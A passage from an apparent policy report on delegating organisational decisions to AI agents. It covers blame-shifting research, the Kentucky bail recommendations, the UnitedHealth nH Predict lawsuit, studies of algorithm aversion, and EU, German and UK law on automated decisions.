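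The scenario covers only one type of mistake, in which the judge is lenient and somebody dies. It can't show how people would react if a judge followed an algorithm's advice to jail a man who would never have driven drunk again. People would probably never find out that jailing him was a mistake.

### People who work alongside AI

Responsibility is less clear when a person and an AI system handle cases together. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with 1,801 participants in total, about two-member teams that process bank loans. The bank found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but participants weren't told which member had caused it. The human employee's partner was an AI system in half of the versions and a human colleague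 in the other half. Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100.

Participants held the employee 7 to 14 points more responsible when the partner was an AI system rather than a human colleague, even when they imagined themselves as the employee. In the first study, they gave themselves about 48 points of responsibility when they worked with AI and 41 when they worked with a colleague. The effect was similar for a minor filing error and for falsified financial information.

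Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. Participants thought the AI system had less freedom than a colleague to decide how to act. In the study that measured this belief, it accounted for a little under half of the effect. Beliefs about whether the system had a mind did not explain the effect. This is broadly consistent with Oexl's result, in which the intermediary who could only start a random draw received no extra punishment.

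There are several reasons to be cautious about the studies by Nyilasy and colleagues. They did not preregister them, so they had not publicly committed to their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Participants judged imaginary teams in a single industry. They also had to divide all the responsibility between the employee and the partner, so giving the AI less meant giving the employee more, and they could not blame the vendor or the executives who bought the system. Ozer and colleagues asked about each party separately and found that people could blame an algorithm without excusing the judge.

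Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect could even reverse if people believed the AI had broad delegated authority, or that the employee had to follow a fixed procedure. A person who approves an agent's decisions one by one could then be blamed more than a manager who had delegated them outright. That would fit the results of *Hiding Behind Machines*, but nobody has yet tested it with the kind of agents companies now use.

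### What recommendations did to bail in Kentucky

Kentucky court records show how officials behave in real cases when a recommendation might protect them from blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines about 131,000 bail decisions from 2011 to 2013. A court employee described each case to a judge by phone, and the judge decided in a few minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. A simple scoring tool rated the defendant's risk of being rearrested or missing a court date as low, moderate or high, and judges could ask for the rating.

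In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The ratings were calculated the same way as before, so the recommendation gave judges who already knew a defendant's rating no new information about him. If judges used the tool only for its predictions, their decisions should not have changed.

Lenient decisions for these defendants rose from a starting rate of 31%, by about 15 percentage points relative to decisions for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. The law also required judges to consider the ratings, which some had previously ignored, and this may explain part of the increase. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the ratings in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she concluded that the recommendation itself had increased lenient decisions by 30–40%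 for defendants near the high-risk threshold.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a visible mistake less costly to the judge. In her model, the judge requires money when

*P*(misconduct) × *C*(misconduct) > *P*(detention) × *C*(detention)

The left side is the chance of misconduct (a new offence or a missed court date) by a defendant released without money bail, multiplied by the harm this would do to the judge's reputation. The right side is the chance that a defendant who must post money will stay in jail, multiplied by the harm to the judge from detaining someone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of misconduct is 20% and its harm is 10, while the chance of detention is 50% and its harm is 3. The expected harm is 2 for release and 1.5 for money bail, so the judge requires money. If a recommendation to release reduces the harm from misconduct to 7, the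 expected harm of release falls to 1.4, and the judge releases the defendant even though the chance of misconduct is still 20%.

This is strong evidence that recommendations change decisions but weaker evidence about why, because Albright did not measure blame. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature wanted them to, or because overruling it meant giving a reason, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The source of the recommendation probably mattered too. A Kentucky judge could point to a law that elected politicians had passed, but a manager who points to a vendor's software may get less sympathy.

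### Expected blame and assigned blame

Kentucky's judges apparently behaved as if a recommendation would protect them from blame, but respondents in Ozer and colleagues' surveys did not blame judges any less for following one. Both findings can be right, because officials act on the blame they expect and learn how much the public assigns only after something has gone wrong.

The blame a manager expects predicts delegation better than the blame she actually receives, because she has to decide whether to use an agent before she knows how people will react to its mistakes. If she wrongly believes that the agent will protect her from blame, she will still delegate. Experience may be slow to correct this belief, since most managers never go through a public scandal.

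Her expectations might also be more accurate than they look. The average survey respondent has little influence over an official's career, but a newspaper, a political opponent or a superior may have a lot. Albright describes a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Some critics objected that the bail did not match the defendant's risk assessment. Critics can use a written recommendation as evidence against anyone who ignored it, even if a survey finds that the public as a whole doesn't care.

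Elections provide further evidence that officials act on expected blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of bail decisions, found that just before the vote, judges running for re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. The number of defendants who committed misconduct before trial changed little, so the extra detentions do not seem to have made the public much safer.

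Neither kind of blame is a good reason to delegate. An organisation should decide based on how often an agent makes mistakes and how much those mistakes harm people, including outsiders. Ozer and colleagues similarly advise policymakers to choose an algorithm for how well it works, since it will not shield them from criticism. An organisation that uses blame to encourage care should direct it at the people who can change the outcome. These may be the managers who set an agent's targets, more than the employee who signs its decisions.

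### The defence that software only guides a decision

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the American health insurer, shows how hard it can be to establish who had that control. The case concerns nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with about six million others in a database to estimate how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. The tool is a predictive algorithm, not an AI agent, but the same dispute could arise over an agent that prepares decisions for a person to sign.

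Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, describes the case of the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to end coverage for patients like him.

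The company denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a "care support tool" that helps patients and staff plan ahead. Its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors. The company says these physicians review each patient's clinical information individually before denying coverage.

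If this account is accurate, nH Predict never had delegated authority over a denial, because a physician had to approve each one first, but it could still have had real authority. Potter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the number of days the tool projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Under such a target, an employee who thought a patient needed two more weeks would have a personal reason to accept the tool's figure. The physician would still sign the denial, but the outcome would depend heavily on the tool and on the managers who set the target.

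The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. Many people have repeated this as a "90% error rate", but it covers only appealed denials, and Potter notes that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those patients may have had unusually strong cases, so the error rate among everyone else could be much lower. Reversals are also common across Medicare Advantage, the private insurance scheme that includes these plans, where patients appealed about 12% of denials in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. The low appeal rate matters at least as much as the high reversal rate, because an insurer receives little blame for a wrongful denial that nobody challenges.

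The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after 2019, when the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This finding cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the new contractor. The court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it, but did not require the source code. It left the question of whether the tool makes coverage decisions for later in the case. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether the company could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026).

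Other companies can use the same defence. Workday, which sells hiring software, has similarly argued that its customers make the hiring decisions. The defence gives organisations an incentive to keep a person's name on every adverse decision, whatever that person contributes. An insurer that openly let an agent deny claims could no longer say that a physician had decided.

### The moral crumple zone

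The person whose name is on a decision may take blame that belongs elsewhere. Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may bear the moral and legal responsibility for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

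One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested to the operators that it had closed. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, who did make mistakes but were relying on instruments that other people had designed.

Case-by-case approval of an AI agent's decisions can put a reviewer in the same position. An official who approves hundreds of an agent's proposals a day will probably miss serious errors, as most of Anthropic's testers did. If Nyilasy and colleagues' results hold outside their scenarios, people will then blame the official more than if a human colleague had made the proposal.

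A reviewer who catches almost no errors is a waste of money under the rule for when approval is worth its cost, but she may still be useful to her employer as someone to blame. An organisation could therefore rationally keep paying for approvals that do nothing for the people its decisions affect, and outsiders could easily mistake this for caution.

Complaints may help to expose such arrangements. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) argues that organisations should treat blame directed at AI as evidence of what went wrong, even though an AI system cannot be morally responsible. For example, when people say they don't understand how a system reached its answer, the problem may be a lack of transparency. When employees say the system would not let them do anything else, the organisation has probably taken too much control away from them. This is an opinion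 article and its categories need more testing, but the second complaint is a useful sign that a reviewer has formal but not real authority.

### How blame affects the order of delegation

People can be blamed for a mistake only if someone notices it and can connect it to them. In Albright's model of bail, everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, but no one can prove it was a mistake to detain someone who would have stayed out of trouble, because that defendant never had the chance. The two errors may be equally common, but a judge who is worried about blame will try much harder to avoid the first.

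Other decisions differ in the same way.

| Mistake | Who is likely to notice | Can they connect it to a person? | Likely arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a defendant who then kills someone | The press and the public | Yes, the judge | A person decides, with advice from software |
| Stopping care that a patient still needs | The patient and family | Partly, through the physician who signed the denial | A person signs, but software may have real authority |
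| Paying a large fraudulent invoice | The organisation's auditors | Yes, if someone approved it | A person approves |
| Never reading a good job application | Almost nobody | Rarely | An agent decides |
| Failing to audit a dishonest tax return | Almost nobody | Rarely | An agent decides |

The two predictions about blame therefore apply to different parts of the same process. Managers will tend to keep a human signature on decisions that could harm an identifiable person or cause a large, traceable loss, especially where officials are personally liable, as some are for public payments. They will be more willing to let agents do the earlier work of choosing cases, gathering facts and ranking options, where a single mistake rarely attracts attention. Agents may then gain real authority over the decisions that humans still sign.

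This prediction covers only blame, which the other forces can outweigh. The Dutch government automated speeding fines once they needed almost no judgement, even though each fine falls on an identifiable person. Blame should matter most for decisions that still need judgement, because people can argue that another official would have decided differently.

Some mistakes can be detected only by comparing many decisions. A rejected applicant can't tell whether an agent misjudged her, but a court or a journalist with the records of 100,000 applicants might find a pattern. Patterns can be easier to find in an agent's decisions than in a recruiter's if the agent's operator logs each one, because busy recruiters rarely log theirs. Managers who delegate triage because nobody complains may therefore be blamed years later for thousands of decisions at once. If they expect this, they will have a stronger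 reason to check an agent's rankings from the start.

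## When people accept or resist decisions made by AI

People may object to a decision by an AI agent even when it is correct. Staff can ignore software they distrust, and an applicant or taxpayer may resent being judged by a machine. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for preferring a human's judgement even when a machine does as well or better. The opposite, preferring the machine's judgement, is called algorithm appreciation. Researchers have found both, and which one appears depends on the task, who is asked and whether they have seen the machine make mistakes.

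### Early experiments on trust in algorithms

Statistical formulas often predict better than experts. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies of health and behaviour in which formulas outperformed people by 10% on average, and examines why so many people still choose human forecasters.

In three of the five experiments, participants played a business school admissions officer and predicted how well real past students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw how far off each one was. Others made their own predictions instead, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's would determine their cash bonus.

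The model was more accurate than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the business school task, and almost twice as large when they ranked American states by air passengers. Most participants who knew nothing about the model's performance chose it. Those who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even though 83% of the people who watched both forecasters saw the model outperform the human. Seeing the model make mistakes consistently reduced participants' confidence in it, but their confidence in the human was mostly unchanged by seeing larger mistakes. When participants were equally confident in both, most chose the human. People may therefore resist an agent that is only as accurate as the employee it would replace.

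*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were more willing to use a model's forecasts when they could adjust them. Participants predicted high school students' results on a maths test, after learning that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use the forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. This rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

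A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how far they could adjust the model's forecasts. People wanted some control, but the amount made little difference. Only 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2.

This helped the participants, because the model was better than they were, and those who could adjust it earned more. It is less reassuring for the oversight of AI agents, because an organisation could win its staff's acceptance with an override so narrow that the agent keeps nearly all the real authority. Staff would accept a bad agent just as readily until people noticed its mistakes.

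Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In their experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, whether they were estimating something about a picture or forecasting the popularity of songs or whether people would be attracted to each other. The preference weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

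These results conflict less than the two papers' titles suggest, because most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also preferred the model until they saw it make mistakes. The type of task may also explain the difference. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 finding by Castelo and colleagues that people rely less on algorithms for tasks they consider subjective than for those they consider objective.

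### What the meta-analyses found

In the meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than humans at the task and the task does not seem to need personal treatment. On average, people preferred AI when both conditions held (*d* = 0.27) and humans otherwise (*d* = −0.50).

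Cohen's *d* here is the average rating of AI minus the average rating of humans, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. If ratings on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a *d* of 0.27 would be a difference of about 0.4 points in favour of AI, and a *d* of −0.50 would be a difference of 0.75 points in favour of humans.

If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person's rating of AI will be higher than another person's rating of a human about 58% of the time when *d* is 0.27, and lower about 64% of the time when *d* is −0.50. Both tendencies are real, but many people's ratings go against them.

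Greater accuracy isn't always enough to make people accept AI decisions. For example, patients often prefer a human doctor even when AI identifies skin cancer more accurately, because they feel that a doctor should understand their particular circumstances (MIT Sloan, *Why our minds sometimes say no*, 2025). People tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales, which doesn't involve anyone's personal circumstances.

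Results also vary widely around these averages. After removing eight outliers, Qin and colleagues estimate that when both conditions hold, 80% of similar studies would find a *d* between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would still find aversion. Independent coders, rather than the participants, rated how capable AI seemed at each task and how much the task needed personal treatment.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 results from 76,142 people and found mild aversion to AI overall (*d* = −0.21). The table gives their results for the four areas of use closest to the decisions that organisations might delegate. The last column is calculated from *d* in the same way as above.

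| Area of use | Number of results | Average *d* | How often a human would get the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations and management | 167 | −0.12 | 53% |
| Investing and finance | 60 | −0.26 | 57% |
| Social welfare | 15 | −0.40 | 61% |
| Legal and public safety | 28 | −0.45 | 62% |

The figures for welfare and public safety are based on few results, but both differ significantly from the figure for operations and management. Hiring is not a separate category.

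Aversion has also faded. In Zehnle and colleagues' detailed results, the average was −0.42 for research published from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for research published since 2020. In the later period, people judged AI to be about as competent as humans (*d* = 0.02), but their feelings about it (−0.17) and behaviour towards it (−0.19) were still somewhat negative. People may therefore accept that an agent is good at a job before they are happy to let it do the job.

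Neither meta-analysis gives much support to the distinction between objective and subjective tasks. Zehnle and colleagues found slightly more aversion for subjective tasks, but the difference was not significant. Qin and colleagues classified tasks by how analytical or emotional they were, which did not reliably predict when people would prefer AI. Robots increased appreciation in Qin and colleagues' analysis but produced some of the strongest aversion in Zehnle and colleagues'. Robots matter little for decisions such as approving invoices, but this disagreement shows how much such results can depend on which studies a team includes and how it classifies them.

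Both meta-analyses also predate today's AI agents. The newest articles on Qin and colleagues' list date from 2022, and the newest in Zehnle and colleagues' data from 2023. People probably now consider AI more capable than humans at many more tasks, which would meet one of Qin and colleagues' conditions more often. The need for personal treatment may change more slowly. An agent that can discuss a claimant's circumstances could make its decisions feel more personal, but the claimant may still want a human to listen.

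### Agents that act instead of advising

Most of these experiments asked people whether they would take a machine's advice or how they felt about its judgement. Delegating authority to a machine goes further, and Zehnle and colleagues' results suggest that people are more averse to AI when it has more autonomy. Aversion was −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy, but close to zero (−0.05) for AI with limited autonomy. The "extensive" category was broad, though, and covered about 80% of the results. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), another meta-analysis, covering 287 results, also found that an AI's role and capability significantly affect whether people accept it.

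Wheeler and colleagues asked directly about agents in a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI, conducted between April and July 2026. Each respondent saw nine of 45 possible tasks, such as booking travel or getting support in emotional distress, and said how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Most answers fell between "none", which respondents chose in 16% of cases, and "the entire amount", which they chose in 15%.

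Travel and communication were the most popular tasks to delegate, and mental health was the least popular. Personal finance divided people. It had the third-highest share of respondents who would hand over the entire task (17%) and the second-highest share who would hand over none of it (19%).

In a survey by Wheeler and colleagues, trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of willingness to delegate. People were also more willing if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. Concern about privacy made no clear difference after adjusting for the other factors. The survey collected data at only one point in time, so it can't show whether using AI makes people more willing to delegate or whether willing people use it more.

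Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", in which an agent does much of the work but a person stays involved or has the final say. One respondent wanted the AI to act autonomously but get approval for major changes. Respondents trusted a team of a human and an AI (3.43 out of 5) about as much as a human worker (3.41), and more than an AI agent alone (3.02).

The written answers support only part of this conclusion. About two-thirds of respondents asked for help or collaboration and almost half asked the AI to carry out the task itself, but only 8.8% explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for a person. The question was about how the AI should do the task, so some people may have taken their own approval for granted. But if users mention oversight as rarely at work, an organisation cannot rely on them to demand it.

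Employees seem to want more control than the work requires. Shao and colleagues studied 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. Wheeler and colleagues report that workers in the study most often wanted an equal partnership with AI agents, and that for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary. Employees may have good reasons that a technical assessment leaves out, such as keeping their jobs or doing work they enjoy. But those reasons matter less to the employers who decide whether to buy the agents.

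### Managers, staff and the people decided about

Managers' attitudes matter most, because managers choose whether to delegate. There is little direct evidence on them, but early experiments are suggestive. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were more willing to bet on a model over another person than over themselves, although this compares separate experiments. Logg and colleagues likewise found that people's preference for algorithmic advice weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. If managers are similar, they will give agents their subordinates' decisions more readily than their own. A finance director might let an agent approve a clerk's invoices for years before letting it choose which projects to fund, partly because choosing projects takes more discretion and partly because that decision is the director's own.

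Staff who work with a system can resist it more quietly, by ignoring it. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 workers in children's services in Britain and the United States, where software raised warnings about children at risk, scored cases or summarised their histories. Nine of them combined the software's output with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". Snow had expected some to ignore the software and others to defer to it, but ignoring it was less common and deferring to it was rare.

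These interviews are better evidence of how staff reason than of what they do. Five of the 13 people interviewed were not using the tool and had to describe what they would do, and few professionals are likely to tell an interviewer that they just follow the computer. At one British site, staff weren't using the tool because nobody required them to. Dutch food inspectors had less choice, since they needed a supervisor's permission to depart from INSPECT's verdict. How much staff attitudes affect delegation depends heavily on such rules.

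Snow also told interviewees about a boy whom the software rated as low-risk apart from poor school attendance. In an almost identical case a week earlier, staff had taken no action, and the child turned out to be suffering abuse. Several said they would now be more cautious despite the rating. Snow interprets this mainly as bias from a vivid memory, but accepts that some of it may have been reasonable learning. Either way, a single serious mistake could make experienced staff override a tool that is usually right. Whether staff could modify the tool also seemed to affect how they used it, which fits Dietvorst and colleagues' finding about control.

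The people a decision concerns usually have the least influence over whether an agent makes it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested public attitudes with 1,198 people in Britain. Each read three short descriptions of how the government handles tax returns, welfare applications and bail risk assessments. Officials did the work in some versions, while in others AI did it and brought benefits such as greater efficiency. Some of the AI versions also included a problem: the government had become dependent on the AI, its decisions were hard to challenge, or nobody could properly examine how it reached them.

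Reading about AI's benefits raised trust in government to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, from 3.21 in the version with human officials. It also raised the feeling of losing control over government decisions, from 4.14 to 4.50. When the description added any of the three problems, that feeling rose to about 5.4 and trust fell below its level with human officials. Between 66% and 71% of the people who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI.

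The size of these effects depends partly on the content of the descriptions. People read about the advantages and faults of AI, but not about comparable faults in human officials, who can also be slow, inconsistent or hard to challenge. The pattern was similar for tax, welfare and bail, so the experiment gives little reason to expect the public to accept AI much earlier in one of these areas than in the others.

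Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which people welcome AI while it makes services faster, then turn against it as they learn what they have given up. This is a prediction, because the experiment did not follow anyone over time. But trust fell when people read that they could not challenge the AI, so public bodies have a practical reason to provide a real way to challenge an agent's decisions before they expand its authority.

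### How well attitudes predict delegation

Surveys and experiments on attitudes are a poor guide to what organisations will do. Most ask people what they think or what they would choose in a hypothetical case. Only about 15% of the results in Zehnle and colleagues' data measured actual behaviour, 12% came from studies in which choices had real consequences for participants, and under 5% came from outside the laboratory or an online survey. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation of AI was stronger in stated attitudes than in behaviour, so people may say they welcome AI and then hesitate to use it.

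Anthropic's data showed that experienced users of Claude Code gave it more freedom, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' early results suggest that people would give AI less freedom as they see it make mistakes. The Claude Code users must have seen it make many mistakes, but they could interrupt it, undo most of the damage and get a lot of work done. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' laboratory studies had no such benefits to set against the errors.

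People rarely get to veto the way an organisation makes decisions about them. The Netherlands did not ask speeding drivers whether they would prefer a police officer to decide their fines. A patient may not know that their insurer uses software to predict the length of their stay. A low rate of complaints or appeals is therefore weak evidence that people accept such a system.

Attitudes influence delegation most when people can act on them. Customers can move to a competitor, and a strong job applicant can take another offer. Citizens can't choose a different tax office, but they can vote, protest or go to court. This pressure works slowly and often follows a scandal, so it is more likely to reverse a delegation than to prevent one. Like the fear of blame, it gives organisations a reason to keep a person visibly involved, even if that person changes very few decisions.

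### Spending, hiring and enforcement compared

Resistance to AI decisions will slow delegation least in spending. Most suppliers want the right payment on time and have little reason to care whether a person approved it. Matching an invoice to an order needs no personal treatment, and people can easily believe that software does it better. Wheeler and colleagues found that many people would keep AI out of their own finances, which is a reason for caution, but managers are less personally attached to the company's money.

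A recruiter may think of ranking CVs as an impersonal task that AI does well, while applicants consider it very personal (MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*). The recruiter chooses whether to use AI, so ranking and screening can pass to agents despite applicants' preferences. Applicants' objections should carry more weight in later stages, when the employer has a few good candidates it doesn't want to lose. Even then, applicants will not always object, and many have picked an AI interviewer when an employer offered one as an option.

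In Zehnle and colleagues' data, people resist AI decisions more in enforcement and benefits than in business operations or finance, and this resistance comes from those with the least power to refuse. The difference from business operations is moderate and rests on few studies, so a government that expects large savings could easily decide to accept the complaints. It will get fewer complaints if it starts with work the public doesn't see, such as choosing which tax returns to audit.

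## Where the law requires a human decision

The law can stop an organisation from letting an agent make a decision, though few laws forbid this outright. Some prevent full delegation by requiring a person to take part in the decision. Others only give people a right to object afterwards, or require the organisation to test its system and keep records, so an agent's decisions can still take effect without prior approval.

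### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law and has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruiting without any human intervention.

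An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person contest the decision, give their point of view and have a human intervene. A law that authorises automation must include its own suitable safeguards.

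The contract exception could cover a good deal of hiring. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities gave the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and may need fully automated screening to produce a shortlist, because its staff could not read them all. Under the same guidelines, an organisation can't escape Article 22 by inventing human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a manager who clicks "approve" on everything would not count.

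### The SCHUFA ruling

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether a score could itself be a decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells lenders estimates of how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, named only as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions.

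The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low. On those facts, the CJEU ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the lender could not have explained it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

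In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lender had formal authority over the loan, but much of the real authority lay in the score. The court imposed legal duties on the company that produced it. That ruling weakens the defence UnitedHealth and Workday have used in American courts, that their software only guides a customer's or a physician's decision. The court also described Article 22 as a "prohibition in principle", which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. This matters to job applicants, who rarely know that software rejected them.

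The ruling left the German court to decide whether a national law authorised credit scores, which that court seriously doubted. It did not ban the scores or define how much reliance on them is too much. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's account of how closely lenders followed the scores. A recruiter who departs from an agent's ranking in one case out of five might or might not be relying on it too much.

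It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when an organisation runs its own agent. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the ruling as covering decisions in which humans take part but nearly always follow the score. That is plausible, but the court reasoned partly that neither SCHUFA nor the lender would otherwise have to explain the score. An employer that runs its own agent can't shift the duty to another company in the same way.

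Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. National governments also resisted this change, and the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, presents a compromise that keeps the prohibition.

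The compromise would still make the contract exception easier to use. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would let an organisation rely on the exception even if a human could make the same decision. An employer with a few hundred applicants could then more easily argue for automated rejections, but would still have to show that the decision was necessary for a contract.

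None of this is law yet. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but that Parliament had not adopted one and faced more than 1,000 amendments. Until governments and Parliament agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications, deciding promotions and dismissals, assessing creditworthiness, and granting or withdrawing public benefits. It also includes parts of policing, migration control and the courts.

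Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

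None of this creates a general rule that a person must approve each decision. An employer that lets an agent reject applicants might satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act by having a trained employee monitor the results, with the power to stop the agent. The employer would still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act is stricter about systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to identify people at a distance. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it.

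The Act also lets a system on the list avoid the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment, unless it profiles individuals. Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision‐Making*, note that this test depends on a system's role in decision-making. An agent that sorts documents by type could qualify, but one that scores applicants could not, because scoring people's likely performance is profiling.

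Most of these duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the May agreement on a new timetable for high-risk systems, including those used in employment and migration. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

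The delay gives employers and public bodies more than a year to delegate decisions before the oversight rules apply. They may have a reason to hurry, because the Act as passed in 2024 exempted many systems already in use when the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. Systems used by public authorities, however, had to comply by August 2030. AI agents may not keep such an exemption for long, because organisations often replace the underlying model.

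### Countries that allow automated decisions

In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a public authority to fully automate an official decision only if another law permits it and the decision involves no discretion and no room for judgement. A computer could therefore charge a fixed fee but not decide whether someone's hardship justifies waiving it.

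When Germany adopted section 35a, this rule prohibited little that software could do well. AI agents can now read a hardship claim and propose a reasoned answer, so the rule blocks delegation that is technically possible. The government can't delegate these decisions to an agent, however accurate, unless it changes the law or removes the discretion by replacing the hardship test with a fixed income limit, much as the Dutch did with speeding fines.

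German tax and social security laws are more permissive and allow a fully automated decision whenever there is no reason for an official to handle the case individually. Tax offices and benefits agencies make very large numbers of decisions, many of them unwelcome, so the stricter rule does not apply to some of the decisions that affect the most people.

Britain inherited Article 22 from the EU and has since relaxed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions without human involvement. They must tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For most other decisions, the law has in effect replaced human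 involvement beforehand with review afterwards.

The British Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so an organisation that adds a token reviewer should still have to provide the safeguards. Regulators and courts will decide what counts as meaningful.

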